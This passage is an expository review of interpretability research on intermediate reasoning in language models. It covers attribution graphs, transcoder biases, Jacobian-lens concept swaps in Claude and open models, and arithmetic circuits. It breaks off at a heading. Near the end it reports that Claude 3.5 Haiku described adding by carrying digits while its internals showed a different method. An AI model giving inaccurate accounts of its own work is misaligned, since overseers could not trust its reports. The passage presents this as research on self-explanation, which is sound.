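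Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, though they normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under the intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each line. It produced the new rhyme about equally often with both, so the altered line had not made that rhyme easier to reach.

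This test is not very sensitive, because many words can complete a rhyme, whereas the Haiku experiment inserted one particular word. The largest Qwen model also showed some planning of short phrases, such as "in the night". Still, the rhyme experiment is evidence about Haiku, and perhaps about models of similar ability, rather than about transformers in general.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present only successes, which they call a biased sample, and say that even these graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas graph is good evidence that Haiku can form an intermediate variable, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so. The failures on the other three quarters of prompts aren't evidence that Haiku used shortcuts, because a graph can also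 fail when the model has intermediate steps that the method can't represent.

The transcoder is one source of failure. In Haiku, its imitation had a normalised error of 21.7%, and on unusual prompts error nodes can make up most of the graph. The local replacement model can also match the original model's output through a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short links in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains, unless an intervention on the original model confirms the whole chain, as it did for Texas.

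Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to particular positions, only what information moved between them. For instance, when Haiku picks 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the choice to a feature on the right option but doesn't explain how the model recognised it as right. In the French version of the "small" prompt, "opposite" seems to influence "large" by changing which positions attention heads attend to. The graph can't show that interaction, although the swap demonstrates its effect. Missing such interactions makes a model look more additive than it is.

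Cross-layer transcoders can also hide a middle step that really exists. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a research post on LessWrong, demonstrates this with a tiny network that the researchers built by hand. It takes four binary inputs and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly, but it used only features in the first layer, which worked as a lookup table. It had turned a two-step computation into a one-step one. A standard transcoder, trained separately for each layer's output, found the second step.

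The penalty on active features causes this bias. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature in a later layer adds more. The researchers found signs of the same bias in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The cross-layer transcoder traced almost all the influence on the answer to the first two layers, while the single-layer version spread it fairly evenly across layers. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true computation in Gemma, so the single-layer version could show steps that the model doesn't take.

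This bias makes the Texas finding somewhat more credible, because the middle step appeared in the graph even though the method tends to skip such steps. It also makes the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" less certain, since part of that edge could be a two-step computation that the transcoder has collapsed into one.

### Open models and automatic grouping

Other groups have found the same two steps with different tools. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describes a graph of Gemma 2 2B for a reworded Dallas prompt. Texas features became active before "say Austin" features, and the graph again included shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The report also warns that a graph traces one prompt and is not a general algorithm, and that transcoders can break up the geometry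 of a model's representations. The second problem matters more for the addition circuit in the Haiku study than for the Texas example.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, report that earlier work on Llama 3.1 8B found very similar two-hop circuitry using the model's own neurons. That work used no transcoder, so the Texas step can't be just a product of transcoder training.

For these results, people still decided which features belonged together. A researcher who expects to find Texas might put a loosely related feature in the Texas group, and annotating one graph can take an hour or two. Several teams have therefore automated the grouping. Arora and colleagues group neurons by which input words activate them and which outputs they promote. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), compare how features respond to a set of related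 prompts.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on the words it promotes and five texts that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about five cents for a small graph.

In a test of the groups, a language model read a group's description and ten feature descriptions, then had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It chose correctly 81% of the time for these groups when they were about the size of groups people make, compared with 67% for groups made by people and 10% by chance. The two kinds of group scored about the same on a similar test with texts. These scores measure how coherent a group is, not whether the network uses the group's features together.

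Patel and colleagues then ran the method on Gemma 2 2B with 100 two-hop questions about capitals. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. The method found a group of features for the right state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. People checked the other three and found that two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had not grouped, while one had none.

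This largely answers the worry about selection, at least for this type of question, because the researchers counted failures as well as successes. They also pruned the graphs to the 40 to 80 most influential nodes, so the features were influential and not just decodable somewhere in the network. Patel and colleagues used single-layer transcoders, which avoid the bias specific to cross-layer transcoders.

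GPT-5 mini was given the question and the model's top three predictions when it formed the groups, so it could have inferred that a question about Dallas should involve Texas. It had to start from features in the graph, but it could still have included some that fit a group only loosely. Patel and colleagues therefore tested the groups causally. Setting a group to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its strength raised it.

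These effects appeared both on questions Gemma answered correctly and on ones it got wrong. So in some of the 97 graphs, the model had the right intermediate step but did not reach the right capital. Biran and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other open models.

Suppressing and amplifying are also weaker tests than replacement, because a fixed connection from Texas to "Austin" would produce the expected result in both. The 97 successes show that Gemma usually represents the intermediate place and that this representation affects the answer, but not that a second lookup uses it, or how much of each answer comes through a shortcut.

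## Swapping unspoken concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The experiments in Haiku tested every replacement for Texas with the same question, about capitals. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic swapped one concept for another inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, and repeated the same swap with different questions.

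### Reading a concept with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, introduced earlier, relies on a matrix called the Jacobian, which describes how a very small change to a vector shifts the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 prompts that resemble training text and took an average for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right]$$

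Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one. To read a vector, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding, and "norm" is the rescaling that usually comes before it. The result is a ranked list of words. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this method would be the logit lens.

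The averaging matters because a single prompt mixes two effects. When a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, the state for spider makes the word "spider" more likely at some point, but it also makes "8" more likely because that is the answer to this question. Most of the thousand prompts have nothing to do with legs, so the effect on "8" should largely disappear from the average.

Counting later positions also matters, as Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in an invited response to the paper (in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, collected by Anthropic). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball along with much else about him. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up soon, so a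 lens that considers only the next word can easily miss it.

An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate step. Nanda suggests that this is because the trained map captures whatever usually follows from a state, including the results of later computation. The Jacobian measures only the effect of a tiny change to the state, which is too small to trigger much new computation.

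The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens to write. In roughly the first third of the layers, its token lists are mostly uninterpretable, and nobody knows whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens as an expectation over the model's upcoming words and finds that it mostly reflects a few concepts over a short stretch of text. The paper also proposes a modified version that recovers the right intermediate concepts significantly more often.

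The swap introduced earlier uses the same directions to exchange the amounts of two concepts in a vector. The directions can overlap, so the researchers solve for both amounts together. They swap the amounts at every position in the prompt, across a band of middle layers.

### From eight legs to six

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't name the animal, and Sonnet answers only "8", but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept of spider with ant, the model's most likely answer became "6".

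A similar experiment used a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end with "the morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, as it did in the rabbit experiment on Haiku. "Morning" and "light" often occur together, so a general association could explain part of this, but the model put both words in the right order at the end of the line.

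In a third example, the prompt gave Sonnet a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. It described the latest outcome as having made the model either happy or sad, and included an instruction to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these groups of words reversed the choice in both versions. The prompt mentions both strategies, so the model only had to select one. Nanda found this example particularly convincing, because there is no obvious reason for a full stop at the end of the user's message to carry a word like "switch" unless the model is going to use it.

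The middle concept can also be in a different language from the answer. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet gave the Chinese word for "big", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside it. Swapping these English words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Nanda gives this less weight because a word and its translation probably have similar vectors, so changing one may directly change the other.

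The systematic test used 50 two-hop questions. For each one, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the true middle concept for a random one from the same category. They counted the swap as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely output. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

These rates include the failures, unlike the five successful replacements reported for Haiku 3.5. However, the direction for ant might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer along with the concept.

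### Separating the concept from the answer

Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the middle concept (spider for ant) or the answer ("8" for "6") over different ranges of layers. If the concept swap worked only by inserting part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet, the concept swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which an inserted answer can't easily explain.

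Nanda considers a subtler version of the same worry. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the network might separately represent a general "Frenchness" and the need for a capital city. Adding the two could give Paris without a second lookup, just as adding Frenchness to the need for a country could give France. This is the sum of fixed lists discussed earlier, expressed as directions.

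On Sonnet, swapping the middle concept (such as France) worked clearly better in the middle layers than swapping the answer (such as Paris). Nanda therefore thinks it unlikely that the two are both just parts of Frenchness in that model, since swapping either one should then work about equally well at any given layer. The timing shows that the concept has its effect before the answer does, but not whether later layers look up only the fact the question needs or every fact about the country at once.

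Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the lens had found the part of the representation that the model uses. They built a representation of each middle concept without the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied China through different clues and contained different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into the part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and the remainder.

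The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. On 90 two-hop questions, the researchers tried swapping each part:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| The two lens directions alone | 60% |
| The lens part of the separate representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions clamped | 6% |

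Clamping holds the amounts along those directions at their values from the normal run. Without clamping, changing the remainder could cause later layers to write the new concept into the lens directions. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that most of the remaining effect arose this way.

So a small part of what an ordinary probe might detect about China had a great deal of direct influence on the answer, and the rest had little. The 6% figure may exaggerate this difference, because the clamp also keeps the original concept in place. If the true middle concept is China and the researchers change the remainder to France, the lens directions still indicate China and work against the change.

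### One swap under several questions

To test whether different computations can use the same internal state, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and made the same France-to-China swap in the model's internal state for each. Sonnet's answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds a question about currency, which the model answered with the yuan after the swap.

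The swap can't have produced these answers by simply pushing the output towards "Beijing" whatever the question. If the network kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question and the swap changed only one copy, at most one answer would have changed. The four computations therefore read either a shared state or separate copies that all use the same direction.

The larger test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and four items in each category. That gives 12 ordered pairs of items for each of 16 questions, or 192 trials. The swap put the right new answer first in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 (53%).

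Most of the failures occurred where the lens had detected little of the original concept. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the concept was present by the cosine similarity between the model's normal activations and the concept's lens direction. Countries had the highest similarity and were the easiest to swap, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent "four" in a different direction from the lens direction for the word "four".

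The design of the swap makes such failures almost inevitable. It exchanges the amounts of two concepts, so if the vector contains hardly any of the first along the chosen direction, there is little to exchange. A failed swap for number words therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a shared state for them. Having little to exchange also helps explain why doubling the strength made some failed swaps succeed.

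These prompts state "France", so the model doesn't need to infer it. The test is whether the model uses its internal state for the country, and how many computations can share that state. The results look like an interaction between the country and the question, since the same swap leads to a city under one question and a continent under another. But adding separate lists of scores could produce the same results, as in the emerald example, unless China raises the score of "Beijing" less when the question isn't about the capital.

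Gurnee and colleagues also looked for evidence in the model's weights that many components read these states. They fed individual directions into the next feedforward layer and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, lens directions produced an output about ten times as large as random directions did, while single neurons' output directions produced one about as large as random directions did. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best copy lens directions from one position to another changed the contents of the lens considerably more than disabling random heads in the same layers.

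A state that responds to strong amplification and has attention heads to move it between positions is well suited to use in many computations. But part of the tenfold difference comes from how the researchers chose the directions. The lens selects directions that affect the output through later layers, so one would expect later layers to respond to them more than to a random direction.

### When the model doesn't use a concept it represents

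Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet short passages in languages that the prompt never named. For a Spanish passage, they exchanged Spanish for French at the positions of the question and compared several tasks:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
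| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the Spanish text contained an inserted French sentence. The model still detected this sentence after the swap, although its state at the question now indicated French. Across eight passages, the answers to the naming and inference questions changed to match the swapped-in language on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed.

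The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so reading the lens alone would not have revealed the difference.

The swap did not alter the vectors at the passage, so the model could still attend to the Spanish words when it continued the text, which probably explains part of the difference. But the model could attend to the passage just as well when it was asked for an author, and its answer followed the inserted concept, so the tasks do rely on different information.

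A second experiment used a quantity that the model has to compute, the number of characters in a line of text. Models track this count to determine when to start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages with lines of a consistent width and swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties.

When the model continued a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the length, the swap changed the answer from F (for "forty") to S (for "sixty"). The results were similar across eleven passages.

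The first-letter question is close to the invented paint example. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains a number, so the model has to infer the length and then use it in a further step. The same swap also leads to a number or a letter, depending on the question. The swap could still work through fixed pushes towards "65" and "S", but the two results together are better evidence of a reusable middle step than the France prompts, because here the model worked out the state itself.

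The line-break result shows that a model can use a quantity without representing it in the form the lens reads. Anthropic's researchers call such computations automatic, by analogy with practised human skills. They can't yet predict which computations will be automatic, but they suggest that automatic computations could be defined as those that don't depend on the lens directions. Under that definition, an empty lens result would be evidence only about the format a model uses, not about whether it has an intermediate variable.

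### Removing the strongest concepts

Each swap tests only one concept, so Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, across bands of layers of varying width, to find out which tasks depend on these states in general. They kept the directions for any word among the model's ten most likely outputs in a normal run, so that the removal wouldn't simply prevent it from outputting the answer.

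| Task | Sonnet 4.5 after removal |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment, odd one out, grammatical acceptability, finding an answer in a passage | At or near its normal score, even with the widest band |
| Two-hop questions | Near zero with the widest band |
| Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia, translation, sonnets | Well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
| School mathematics | Much less affected with written reasoning than without |

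The drop on two-hop questions is expected if the model depends on the middle concept. The mathematics result also fits this explanation, because a model that writes out its intermediate results depends less on holding them internally.

Anthropic says the model can recall simple facts without these states, which fits the exam scores better than the trivia scores. Many questions of both kinds require only one fact, but the exam questions list the possible answers. The removal may also damage answers that are still forming at earlier positions, where they aren't yet among the most likely next words and so aren't protected. This could also explain some of the loss on two-hop questions. That makes the swaps stronger evidence than the removal, since they produce a particular new answer.

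In ordinary text, removing the directions changed the model's next-word predictions much less often than it changed two-hop answers. The predictions that did change tended to depend on something the model had inferred from the context, such as, in one passage, the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The altered model still wrote fluently, but its continuation reflected what is generally common rather than the inference.

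### Nanda's replication on Qwen

In the commentary, Nanda accepts the main scientific claim, that models store some intermediate variables in a shared internal space and use them during a forward pass. Nanda already suspected this and needed less evidence than a sceptic might. But Nanda doubts some of the finer claims about this space and regards the lens as a rough approximation to it. Errors in the approximation matter more for interventions than for reading, because an imprecise direction removes only part of a concept and adds something unrelated along with its replacement.

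Nanda also worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They computed the lens from 25 prompts, which should be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten work almost as well as a thousand. They had to write new test questions suited to a weaker model.

The multilingual result held up in Sonnet 4.5, both for reading the middle concept and for swapping it. A test with misspelled words also worked. Swaps had a weak positive effect when the model reported an item it had been asked to think of. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. In the larger Opus 4.5, the intermediate values of a sum had appeared in the lens in the order of the calculation.

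The two-hop factual questions gave the most informative result. Swapping the middle concept raised the probability of the new answer somewhat, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. On some of the prompts that Nanda inspected, the two swaps were about equally effective, as the Frenchness explanation predicts.

Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. A model that can answer only simple two-hop questions will mostly succeed on pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be related closely enough for addition to give the answer. Harder questions might require a real second lookup, but Qwen couldn't answer enough of them. For poetry and arithmetic, Nanda suggests that either the team made a mistake or the model is less capable.

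These explanations are all reasonable, and a smaller model may well do less in a single pass. Still, Nanda describes the core claims as replicated, which is generous when it comes to middle steps. The multilingual test is the one where similar vectors for translated words could produce a false success. The tests that most clearly require one internal result to lead to another either failed or favoured the answer over the middle concept.

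Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, such as one meaning "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous sentences, including crossword clues, lines of poetry and puns. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these phrases, Qwen recognised puns and rhymes less often. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it normally pointed out the pun, but after the change it praised the egg's nutritional value.

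If that interpretation is right, the lens can reveal a state that represents a step the model is about to take, such as identifying the kind of text it is reading. The evidence is preliminary. The researchers chose two prompts per category because the phrases were prominent in them, and removing the phrases, as opposed to pushing away from them, had little effect.

### Later tests on open models

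In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) retested the same Qwen model in September, using a lens built from 1,000 prompts. Their two-hop swap succeeded in 52% of trials. The model answered only 63% of the questions correctly without intervention, so the swap could hardly have succeeded much more often. In the 192-trial test of reuse, swaps succeeded 42% of the time, close to the 40% in Sonnet.

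These results make it less likely that the two-hop result on Qwen was weak because the model couldn't use a middle concept. They don't answer the objection about Frenchness, since swapping the answer might still work better than swapping the country.

When Wang and Reid ablated the lens direction for the concept that a question was about, Qwen kept 72% of its correct answers. It kept all of them when they ablated the direction for an unrelated word, so the effect depends on which concept they remove. Most of the correct answers may have survived because the model has other copies of the concept or uses a shortcut, or because the single direction captures only part of the representation.

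On the language passages, they measured only whether the lens could read the language's name. In Qwen, the name was readable only when the question made the language relevant. In Sonnet, it was readable in every task, and the tasks differed in whether the model used it. The two models may organise this information differently, or the lens may work less well on Qwen. Wang and Reid point out that the lens detects a concept by its influence on later words, so it can't distinguish an absent concept from one the model holds but isn't using.

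Wang and Reid mainly studied looped transformers, which present a further difficulty for swaps. Ouro, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its 48 layers four times. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept in the second loop only, the new answer ranked first in 21% of trials. Often the swap worked at first, but later loops recomputed the original concept from the prompt. Maintaining the swap through all the remaining loops raised success to 38%. If GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, as reports suggest, a swap limited to one loop could fail even when the model does compute the intermediate step.

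Related methods work on models that take images. In one example from *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a vision-language model was shown the Canadian flag and asked to name the administrative division that contains the country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario", but after the researchers changed its representation of the country, it answered "Athens, Attica". They excluded the final answer's tokens when choosing what to change, which reduces the risk that the change inserted the answer directly.

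Results in small models are more mixed. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the method's results did not replicate on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool with ready-made lenses for 36 open models, warns that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and need a narrower range of layers. A failed swap in a small model could therefore be due to either the settings or the lack of a middle step.

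*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports the most detailed test on a small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. The test used the Dallas question and similar ones about American states and countries, and Gemma answered 55 of 97 correctly. In most of its errors, it gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa. Llama 2 made the same kind of mistake on the question about Mozart's mother.

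Zahedi and colleagues changed one position at a time, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had changed all positions at once. Swapping the concept of the state at the city's position, at layer 21 of 34, produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap for countries, at layer 18, worked 98% of the time. Swapping the city, such as Dallas for Oakland, worked less often, 65% of the time for states and 85% for countries. Random changes of the same kind never produced the new capital.

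The state was also readable at the last word of the prompt, a few layers before the capital, but replacing it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of cases for states and 22% for countries. In the Dallas example, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". Later layers apparently used the state at this position only as a word to output. The capital must have come mainly from information at the city's position. Many earlier studies would have taken the appearance of Texas before Austin at the last word as a sign of two-step reasoning there.

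This is also some evidence against the simplest form of addition, in which the state for California just raises the score of "Sacramento". If that were right, the state should also raise the score at the last position, where the model produces its answer. It did so only when the swap was made earlier, before further layers and a transfer between positions.

Other swaps failed because of the lens. When the model had to give the opposite of a word or translate it into French, swapping the word along its lens direction worked at most 7% of the time. Copying the whole vector from a prompt with a different word worked 80–88% of the time, so the vector contained what the model needed. Zahedi and colleagues found that the lens reads words with many meanings poorly, probably because it averages over contexts in which the word means different things. A similar problem might explain the failures with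 number words in Sonnet.

Swaps on the questions about countries succeeded, but they leave open whether the model normally uses the country to find the capital. At the last word, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, as expected if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's position redirected the answer almost every time. Zahedi and colleagues inserted the new country at four times the strength of the old one, which may have been enough to override a shortcut that the model normally uses. Alternatively, the model may have worked out the capital from the country at the city's position before attention carried both to the last word together. Comparing the effect of weaker swaps at the city's position with the effect of blocking any direct link from city to capital would help distinguish these explanations.

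## Mental arithmetic: intermediate values in order and in parallel

Two problems are hard to rule out with questions about capitals. The training text may link a city directly to a capital, and the vectors for a country and its capital may be so similar that swapping one partly swaps the other. Arithmetic reduces both problems. In (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the first sum is 21 and the answer is 49, and ordinary text is unlikely to link these two numbers. Memorising the answers would also take a lot of storage. With three numbers from 0 to 99 and a one-digit multiplier, there are 10 million expressions of this form, and most of them have probably never appeared in any text.

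Arithmetic can also require a model to combine two internal results, such as the rough size of a sum and its last digit, so it is a good task for looking for interactions between them.

### Three values at three depths

Claude Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* traces the values 21, 42 and 49 with the Jacobian lens at the last position of the prompt. None of them appeared in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose through the rankings together and separated about 71% of the way through, where 21 reached first place. The value 42 reached first place about 8 percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

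This is the order the calculation requires. The joint rise before it is harder to interpret. The model may roughly estimate all three values at once, or the lens may favour numbers in general once the model has recognised a sum.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these values, with a form of activation patching that doesn't rely on the lens. For the first sum, they averaged the model's activations over many prompts where that sum was 21, and again over many where it was another number, say 30. They added the difference between the averages to the residual stream at one layer. If the model uses the first sum at that layer, its answer should change from 49 to 67 (30 × 2 + 7).

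Changing the first sum flipped the answer at a depth of around 71% but had no effect at earlier or later layers. Changing the second value flipped it at around 79%, and changing the final value did so only in the last few layers. These are the depths at which the lens had shown each value. If the values were by-products that the model didn't use, changing them would not flip the answer at any depth. The narrow ranges make sense if the model uses each value once. Before 71% the first sum has not formed, so the two averages hardly differ, and soon afterwards the model has already used the sum in the multiplication.

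In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the public version of the commentary discussed earlier, Nanda finds the arithmetic results particularly compelling because the lens shows the values in distinct bands of layers, in the expected order. Nanda considers the patching results, which don't rely on the lens, significant further support. Nanda adds that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the boundaries between the stages may be less sharp than they look. The patching curves also cover only one expression, though with many replacement values.

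### One number with two different effects

Gurnee and colleagues also made an attribution graph of the same expression in Sonnet 4.5, using lens directions as its nodes in place of transcoder features. The values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in order again. The node for 42 received input from 21 and from a node for "doubled", so the model seems to merge the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation before applying it. The researchers tested the graph with swaps:

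| Swap | Effect on the answer | Calculation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 42 replaced by 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 replaced by 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "Doubled" replaced by "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |
| 4 or 17 replaced by another number | Almost none | – |
| 7 replaced by another number | Matching answer more likely, but 49 still first | – |

Replacing 42 with 63 changed the model's answer to 70, and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133. A fixed push towards one answer can't explain both results. Both swaps used the same lens directions for 63 over the same layers, although the amounts they exchanged could differ. The lens picks these directions because they make the word "63" more likely across many texts, so they have no general tendency to produce 133. The best explanation for 133 is that later layers doubled the inserted 63 and added 7.

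This is stronger evidence of a second computation than the country swaps provide. It also suggests that the number and the operation interact, since the effect of 21 should depend on whether the model is doubling or tripling. A more direct test would replace 21 with 30 and "doubled" with "tripled" at the same time. If the two interact, the model should answer 97, whereas independent effects would favour 67 and 70.

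The model seems to do the first addition in a form the lens can't read, because 21 appears in the graph already computed and swapping 4 or 17 has almost no effect. In the earlier test of reuse, swaps of number words similarly failed in all 48 trials at normal strength, while swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48. In both experiments, the prompt contained the numbers. Models may represent numbers from the prompt in one format and numbers they compute in another, but this is a guess from two experiments.

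The graph is also far from complete. The researchers show only a selected part of it, and most of the influence on the answer passes through parts of the activations that don't correspond to any lens direction. The arithmetic test failed in Nanda's replication on Qwen, so a model may need to be quite capable before it calculates this way.

### Two routes to 95

The Claude 4.5 results show values passing from one step to the next but not how a model carries out a single addition. Lindsey et al. and Ameisen et al. studied this in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They recorded how each transcoder feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

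When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it computes the sum's rough size and last digit in parallel. On the first path, features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for totals near 92. On the second path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for totals ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the right answer without carrying a 1.

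To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited groups of features, as in the Dallas experiment. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, also in the nineties. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the rough-size path but did not affect the last digit. The researchers warn against reading much into the particular wrong digits. The 8 in 98 would fit 9 + 9, but by the same logic 6 + 6 should have made the second answer 92.

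### A small table inside a larger computation

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works much like one entry in the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. That table needs only 100 entries, while a table of all the sums the researchers tried would need 10,000. Unlike an entry in Block's machine, the feature supplies only part of an answer, which the network combines with a part it computes separately.

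The entry also depends on both numbers at once, which bears on the requirement of interaction. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries. If the network has only copied the two numbers to the same position, a feature's input $h$ is a sum of one contribution from each. Suppose a feature for "the total is 5" responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Pairing the same contributions differently gives

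$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If both inputs on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to a total of 4 or 6. To avoid this, the network needs a middle step in which features respond to particular pairs, so that later features can combine the pairs with the same total.

A similar argument shows that adding fixed lists of scores can't reliably produce the last digit of a sum. Suppose each input digit has a list of scores for the ten possible last digits, and the network adds the two lists. Adding up the right digit's score over all 100 pairs of input digits gives the same total as adding up the score of the digit one higher (counting 0 as one higher than 9), because both totals use every entry in every list exactly once. The right digit therefore can't score highest for every pair. A network that always gets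 the last digit right on a separate path must let the effect of one input digit depend on the other.

Correct sums alone would not prove this, because adding a separate list of scores for each number can also give the right total for whole numbers. For 36 + 59, if each possible total $s$ gets the score $2s \times 36 + 2s \times 59 - s^2$, then 95 scores highest, at 9,025, while 94 and 96 each score 9,024. The case for interaction therefore depends on the evidence that Haiku has a separate last-digit path.

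The final step may involve less interaction. If every total near 92 gets one point and every total ending in 5 gets another, 95 scores highest with two points, like "emerald" in the invented example. Haiku also has features for totals ending in 95, which receive input from both paths. The two results interact here too if these features' thresholds are high enough to require both inputs, but the graph doesn't show whether they are.

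### What Haiku says it did

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for its answer to the sum in this conversation had the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt, and showed a rough estimate instead of carrying.

The explanation correctly pairs 6 and 9, but the rest describes the method people learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a different process. A model's description of its own steps is therefore poor evidence about its intermediate variables. The graph could have missed a carrying step, but the intervention results fit two separate paths well.

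### The same entry in a journal citation

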